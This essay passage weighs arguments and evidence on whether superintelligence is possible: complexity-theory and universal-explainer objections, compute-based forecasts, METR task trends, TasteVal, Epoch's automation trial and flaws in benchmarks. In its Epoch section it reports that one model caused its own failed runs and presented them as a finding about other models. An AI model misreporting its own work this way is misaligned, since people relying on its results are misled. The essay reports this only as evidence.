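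If van Rooij and colleagues required M to work on any data that a computer can generate efficiently, their proof would work, but it would show only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s, and it doesn't show that any particular pattern is hard to learn.

To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no one can train a program to label those photographs, yet engineers did so in 2012. It would even imply that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones. Programs can learn to label photographs because photographs are highly structured and engineers found a type of network that suits that structure. Human behaviour is also highly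 structured. For example, people's chess moves nearly always obey the rules.

The objection also undermines the claim that real engineers face an even harder problem than Ingenia does. Having perfect data makes Ingenia's problem easier, but having to cope with every possible kind of data makes it harder.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains some of these hard patterns, since people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including encryption. Guerzhoy answers that nobody can learn to predict an encrypted message if the key is missing from the data, and that this failure is uninteresting. It is also no obstacle to superintelligence, because another person couldn't predict the message either.

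The low standard of success creates a further problem for van Rooij and colleagues. Suppose that 1% of human situations involve choosing the next word of a text, and that a program chooses suitably in 90% of those and guesses in the rest, with 10% success. Its overall score is 0.9% + 9.9% = 10.8%, which is clearly above the 10% expected by chance. Language models already choose suitable words far more often than chance, even after reading many thousands of words, so they seem to meet a standard that van Rooij and colleagues say no existing AI meets. The best answer may be that the theorem is about situations whose complexity grows without limit. But people never face situations of unlimited complexity, so a machine could match people without being able to handle such situations.

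Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the original paper. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem without answering the objection, and write that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. They allow in a footnote that AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks".

A second paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human language is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom raised the second possibility, pointing out that we could only find ourselves on a planet where it happened. Evolution's success doesn't contradict the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour,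 but it does count against the broader conclusion that creating a human-level mind is infeasible by any means.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. That remains an empirical question, and the theorem gives little reason to think human behaviour isn't learnable.

### What the theorem would rule out

If someone repaired the proof so that it applied to real human behaviour, it would rule out any fast method that reliably learns human behaviour from samples alone. The claim that training on human data is bound to produce a human-like mind would then be wrong, or at least unjustified.

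Engineers might still succeed without a guarantee, because an intractable problem can have many easy cases, and the human mind is one case of a fixed size. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the stronger claim that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because its results are mostly about fully general solutions to whole families of problems. That claim is too strong, since banks rely on the practical difficulty of breaking ciphers.

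Engineers also have other sources of information. Brain emulation uses measurements of the brain, and a program can learn chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The theorem is about what anyone can learn from samples of behaviour, so it doesn't cover these methods.

Most importantly, a superintelligence doesn't have to be human-like. If a chess program plays a brilliant move that no person would consider, Ingenia would have to count it as a mistake, though it is a success under the performance thesis. Van Rooij and colleagues mainly worried that psychologists would mistake AI systems for models of the human mind, and the difference between being human-like and being capable matters a great deal to that worry. Because of the same difference, their theorem would not refute the performance thesis even if it were repaired.

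In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that computational hardness is a sounder basis for thinking about AI's limits than intuitions about intelligence. Hardness would probably limit a superintelligence, which might be no more able than we are to find the best possible timetable for a large railway. But hardness limits people too, and a machine can outperform them without overcoming it.

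### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch thinks that human-level AI must be possible because, by the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, some program can do whatever a brain does. That doesn't mean the program will be easy to find. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin reports a talk in which Deutsch called human-level AI inevitable but very hard, saw no sign that it was imminent, and denied that progress in ordinary AI was progress towards it. The last claim is harder to defend now that AI systems have found original proofs that mathematicians can learn from.

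Deutsch's argument against minds of a higher kind runs roughly as follows:

1. Brains and computers are universal, so each can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory.
2. People are also "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain.
3. So another mind could have an advantage over people only in speed or memory.
4. People can make up for both with computers, or even with pencil and paper.
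5. So no mind could be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's.

David Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces a passage in which Deutsch cites Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch considered whether aliens might have special hardware for concepts that we lack, and said that such hardware could only be another computer.

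The second step doesn't follow from the first. A laptop is universal in Turing's sense, apart from its limited memory, but it explains nothing until someone gives it the right program. alanf, a commenter who defends Deutsch, insists that a universal explainer is not the same as a universal computer. That distinction makes Deutsch's position more coherent, but it also means that the mathematics of computation doesn't support the second step. The wide range of things people have explained is some evidence for that step, though if there were ideas we could never grasp, we might not notice.

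alanf also argues that once people know how to write human-level AI, they will be able to simulate it, so speed and memory won't limit what they can understand. But running a program isn't the same as understanding what it understands. Searle's man in the Chinese room carries out every step and learns no Chinese, even if the system as a whole understands it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes a similar objection with the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become too large to write down. Given unlimited time and paper, a person could calculate one of these values without being able to make any sense of the result. If a computer understands a theory for us and tells us only what to do, the computer has the ability that we lack.

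### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarizes:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It does best on tasks that it can divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better.
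- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. It doesn't have to be better or faster at the tasks people can do.

Deutsch's argument allows the first two. If human-level AI is possible, as he believes, people could in principle copy it and run it on faster hardware. He rejects the third only if it means a mind with ideas that people could never understand, however long they had.

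### A week at a thousand times human speed

Suppose engineers emulate a good physicist and run the emulation 1,000 times faster than a brain. In one week it would live through 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, enough for a doctorate in a second subject and more than a decade of research. If it never needed to sleep or take time off, it would have 168,000 working hours, which is 84 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

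The rest of the world would seem extremely slow to it:

| Event | How long it takes | How long it seems to the fast physicist |
|---|---|---|
| A cup falls one metre | 0.45 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| A colleague pauses before answering | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Bacteria grow overnight | 12 hours | 1.4 years |
| An experiment runs for a week | 7 days | 19 years |

The physicist would therefore get much further in mathematics or theoretical physics than in biology. A project that needs nine weeks of thought and one week of waiting for an experiment would go only about ten times faster, because the thinking would now take about an hour and a half but the waiting would still take a week. A clever researcher could reduce the waiting by running many experiments at once, or by thinking harder about which ones to run.

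Copying the physicist 1,000 times would add a collective advantage. Together they would live through about 19,000 years in a week. Each could spend the first day, or 2.7 years as the copy experiences it, learning a different field. But they would all start with the same habits and blind spots, and many problems are hard to divide among them. If every step of a proof depends on the one before, 1,000 physicists may finish it barely sooner than one.

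A copy of an ordinary accountant might not be superintelligent. It could master a great deal in 19 years, but might never have an idea as good as Einstein's. Copies of the best people in many fields would have a much stronger claim. They would outperform any individual at most tasks where time is the main constraint, and could do so without having any thought that a human couldn't have. That would satisfy the performance thesis even if Deutsch were right about everything.

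### When more memory amounts to a different kind of mind

Deutsch treats speed and memory as minor differences because people can add more of both. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) criticizes his related claim that all people are equally intelligent and differ only in what they know. By the same reasoning, all universal computers would be equally capable, but some are far too slow or have far too little memory for jobs that others do easily.

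A pencil adds storage, but it doesn't let anyone think about more things at once. People hold about seven items in short-term memory. Suppose a machine can hold 700, and solving some problem depends on noticing how three particular items fit together. There are about 57 million ways to choose three items from 700. A person checking one combination per second from a notebook would need almost two years without a break, while the machine might notice the connection at once. The person could solve the problem in principle, but nobody would try, and Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence requires only that people can't do such things in practice.

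Deutsch could fairly reply that people understand the world through explanations, not by checking combinations. A good explanation reduces many facts to a few ideas, as Newton's theory of gravity did for falling apples and the orbits of planets. If everything worth knowing has a short explanation, a small short-term memory may not matter much.

Nobody knows whether everything does. Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills more than 250,000 pages in its written versions, though mathematicians may find a shorter one. Someone who read 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years to finish it, while the fast physicist would take five days. Deutsch would be right that a person could also understand the proof, but by the time that person finished reading, the physicist would have had the equivalent of almost 14,000 years to think about what to prove next.

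## What forecasts of superintelligence lose if the assumption fails

An argument that superintelligence is possible doesn't give a date for it. To estimate a date, forecasters have relied on three kinds of evidence: the computing power of the brain, the measured progress of AI systems, and expert opinion.

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts based on the brain. They estimated how many operations it performs each second and projected when affordable computers would perform as many. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith (2020) made a more careful estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used that estimate the same year to forecast when developers could afford to train a comparably capable AI. The research group METR tracked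 the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, without using estimates of the brain's computation.

The table shows how each method fares if one of the theses about the mind is false.

| Method | Rule thesis false | Computation thesis false | Simulation thesis false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's computing power (Moravec, Kurzweil, Carlsmith, Cotra) | No effect | No effect, if a computer can still simulate the brain | The estimate loses its basis |
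| Measured performance (METR's task lengths) | No effect | No effect on the method | The data still hold, but some tasks might stop improving |
| Expert surveys | Little effect, since few experts now expect people to write the rules | Depends on the experts' reasons | Experts who reasoned from the brain should revise their dates |

Some older forecasts depended on something like the rule thesis. In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and he expected people to write the programs.

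Surveys are the hardest forecasts to assess because respondents give dates, not theories of the mind. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite a large 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave superhuman general-purpose AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. In January 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus put human-level AI at 2032. Both figures are now dated, and the survey's was shaky even then, because the answer was 2116 when the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation instead of every task.

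### From synapses to operations per second

Carlsmith begins by granting that a powerful enough computer can perform any cognitive task a brain can. This is close to the simulation thesis, so the estimate can't also be evidence for that thesis. The main method starts from synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other:

1. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. On average, a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals therefore cross synapses every second.
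3. Simulating the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers.
4. So between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second should be enough to match what the brain can do.

The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. A factor of 100 comes from step 3, because neuroscientists disagree about how much of what happens at a synapse matters.

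Carlsmith compared this range with estimates from other methods. One takes a part of the brain whose function engineers can already imitate and scales it up, as Moravec did with the retina. He estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ instructions a second to do the retina's work. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Another method sets an upper limit using the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that.

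Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not to be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks, with a less than 10% chance that it needs more than 10²¹. The estimates don't assume that the brain does arithmetic, so they still hold if the computation thesis is false. They also aren't estimates of the minimum, since a machine might do the same tasks with fewer operations by another method.

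In 2020 a chip that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about $10,000, so ten of them would have matched the central estimate. Human-level AI still didn't exist, because nobody had the software for it. As Carlsmith notes, training a system also takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier took about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but about 10¹⁹ to train.

Cotra therefore asked how much computation the training would take. She based her lowest estimate on what a brain performs as a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹ operations, came from the whole of evolution. Weighing these and several estimates in between, she put the median date for AI that transforms the economy at about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. By 2022, developers had used more than 10²⁴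 operations in a training run without getting anything like an adult mind, so that much computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

### If the brain were a million times costlier

Suppose that the inner workings of each neuron matter much more than Carlsmith assumed, and matching a brain takes 10²¹ operations a second instead of 10¹⁵. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. A million is about 2²⁰, so at that rate the millionfold increase would take 20 doublings and delay the forecast date by 15 years.

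The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Increase needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training grows as fast as new capacity, 2.5 times a year | 10⁶ | 15 years |
| It grows 4.5 times a year, roughly as the largest training runs did up to 2024 | 10⁶ | 9 years |
| It grows 2.5 times a year, but a larger model also needs proportionately more training data | 10¹² | 30 years |
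| Spending stops growing, and the price of computing halves every two years | 10⁶ | 40 years |

The growth assumed in the second row can't last long, because single training runs can't keep growing faster than the total supply of chips. The first and third rows assume that people will keep building data centres at the present rate for decades, which is also doubtful. But better training methods would shorten every delay in the table. So if forecasters have enormously underestimated the brain's computation, the forecast dates would move back by between a decade and half a century, and the forecasting method would still work.

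Forecasts lose more if the brain relies on a process that no computer can simulate. If Penrose is right about neurons, step 3 of Carlsmith's calculation has no answer, because no number of operations reproduces the effect of a signal, even on faster chips. That leaves no figure to multiply by the number of signals. The energy limit fails too, because it only limits how many ordinary operations a brain could be performing. A computer might still match people in some other way, but the brain would no longer be evidence of how much computing power that takes.

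Landgrebe and Smith dispute a different part of the forecasts. Carlsmith's figure is for a computer that already has the right software, but Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone will ever have that software, because they claim nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain.

None of this affects measurements of what AI systems have done. If a program fixed a software bug last year, that remains true however neurons work.

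### Extrapolating performance

In a 2025 study, METR measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The best model at the time had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about an hour, and the task length for that success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A month of work, about 167 hours, is between seven and eight doublings from one hour. If the trend continued, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with the same reliability around the middle of 2029.

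This forecast depends on the trend continuing and the tasks resembling other work, not on a theory of the mind. Newer forecasts also try to estimate how much AI will speed up AI research, which depends partly on how well AI chooses experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that skill separately from programming. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. Twenty-four experts, recruited from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, did the same job with the same coding agent.

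One sample task, which wasn't used in the test, starts with about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages. The researcher has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. All nine languages count equally towards the score, but the pool has more than 100 times as much Mandarin as Zulu. Repeating the Zulu pages, filtering out junk and reordering the documents might all help, and each experiment uses part of a budget of 40 hours on one chip.

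A model counts as twice as efficient as the best expert if it needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

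The models' final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at matching the experts' results, but their lead over those results at the end of the budget has grown far more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn entered their faster rate into the published AI Futures Model, using settings forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that the parts of research they didn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast. Those assumptions could easily be wrong, but they are about AI research, and the faster rate came from tests of models, not the brain.

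People who work with AI are also getting faster. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to speed up a training program. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment covered only one task and measured people and AI together.

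### Real work

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, tried to automate its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list eleven of the tasks in *The Epoch Brief*, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results as they would an employee's. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the missing requirements may be the hard ones, and a person who handed in such work would have to redo it.

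The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it drew a chart too crowded to read. However, Hong and colleagues had to drop another chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work.

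In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including these two newer ones, and none met the employee standard.

Results from the middle of the year were worse. The College Fix reports that every system tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier of an exam with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may be out of date.

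Models have improved very rapidly on other tests. According to Mantell and Stewart, in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Mollick (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, but still falls well behind in some important areas.

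So AI systems in late 2026 are not superintelligent, since they don't yet meet one research group's standard for its ordinary staff. But these failures are not evidence of an ability that computers can't have. A simple check for unfinished runs would have caught the mistake with the answer limit.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have become so unreliable that rising scores are poor evidence of general ability.

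Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software, on which the best models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected working solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory, presumably because they had seen them in training.

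Memorized solutions raise a model's score, while a test that rejects correct answers lowers it. If 82 of the 500 problems were unfair, a model that solved all the others without having memorized any solutions would score only about 84%. The audit therefore shows that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models, but not whether it had overstated their ability overall.

Landgrebe and Smith give other examples. Some models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. AI judges tend to favour longer answers. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company enters 20 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each one's rating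 by 10 points, the highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith relate all this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Others share the concern. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. The November test on Epoch's own work also supports the concern, because the two models that top Epoch's combined index of benchmarks were among the six that fell short of its employee standard.

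The critics' case is weaker where they compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor designed to limit leaks. They note that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, though they accept that longer and harder tasks explain part of the drop. By June 2026, Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* was reporting 80.3% for Fable 5, a figure that Landgrebe and Smith's October essay leaves out. Part of SWE-bench Pro is public, so leaks may account for some of the rise, but the rise still weakens the case for treating the low score as a sign of a limit.

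Landgrebe and Smith write that it would be a mistake to treat bad benchmarks as proof of their own thesis that no machine will ever have general intelligence. A broken test can't establish whether an ability is present or absent. They also grant in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

They do predict that machines will fail on tests that developers keep secret and continually renew. TasteVal comes fairly close to such a test, and models beat the experts on it. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote its tasks from scratch, have not released them, and hid the final test data from the models. They also had every run checked for cheating, and found none in the submissions that counted for the current leading models.

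Landgrebe and Smith could reply that each task still came with a clear score to aim for, which is rare in real life. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the comparison favored the experts, who had known how they would be scored. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the models' success depends on having a clear target. An older model, Opus 4.5, lost a similar proportion but from a much lower starting point, so performance without a clear target seems to be improving too.

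### What a hidden ability would look like in the data

Suppose that people have some ability that depends on a process no computer can reproduce, and that some tasks can't be done well without it. Computers would improve at other tasks and get stuck on those. The following scores are invented, and people score 80 on each kind of task:

| Model generation | Writing code | Designing graphics | Choosing research questions | Average |
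|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 42 | 51 |
| 4 | 90 | 65 | 42 | 66 |
| 5 | 97 | 85 | 42 | 75 |

Graphics ability lags behind coding ability for a while and then catches up, but the ability to choose questions stops improving at about half the human level. The average keeps rising, so a forecaster who watched only a combined index could miss the stall for years.

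If AI progress on a task stalled, the cause could still be too little training data, no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one, or so much disagreement among people that no model could score higher. A non-computational human ability would be the most likely explanation only if new methods, more data and more computing power all failed to help, while people continued to do the task well.

The best candidates at present involve judging what is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but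 mostly fail to pick better questions. These results show gaps at a single point in time, and only repeated tests can show whether they are closing.

The ability to produce new ideas is another thing machines might lack. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and none contained a component absent from the existing literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this test found no ability that people have and machines lack. Models before GPT-5.6 Sol rarely submitted ideas that altered the structure of a known method, but such submissions have become more common since. AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, where Penrose's argument would suggest they should stall.

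How much a real stall would matter depends on how many tasks need the missing ability. A machine that could never choose good research questions might still greatly outperform people at nearly everything else. But if good management, teaching, diplomacy and science all needed that ability, progress in all of them would level off, and forecasts based on earlier trends would be badly wrong. If no such stall appeared, forecasters could safely ignore the possibility that people think by a process no computer can simulate.
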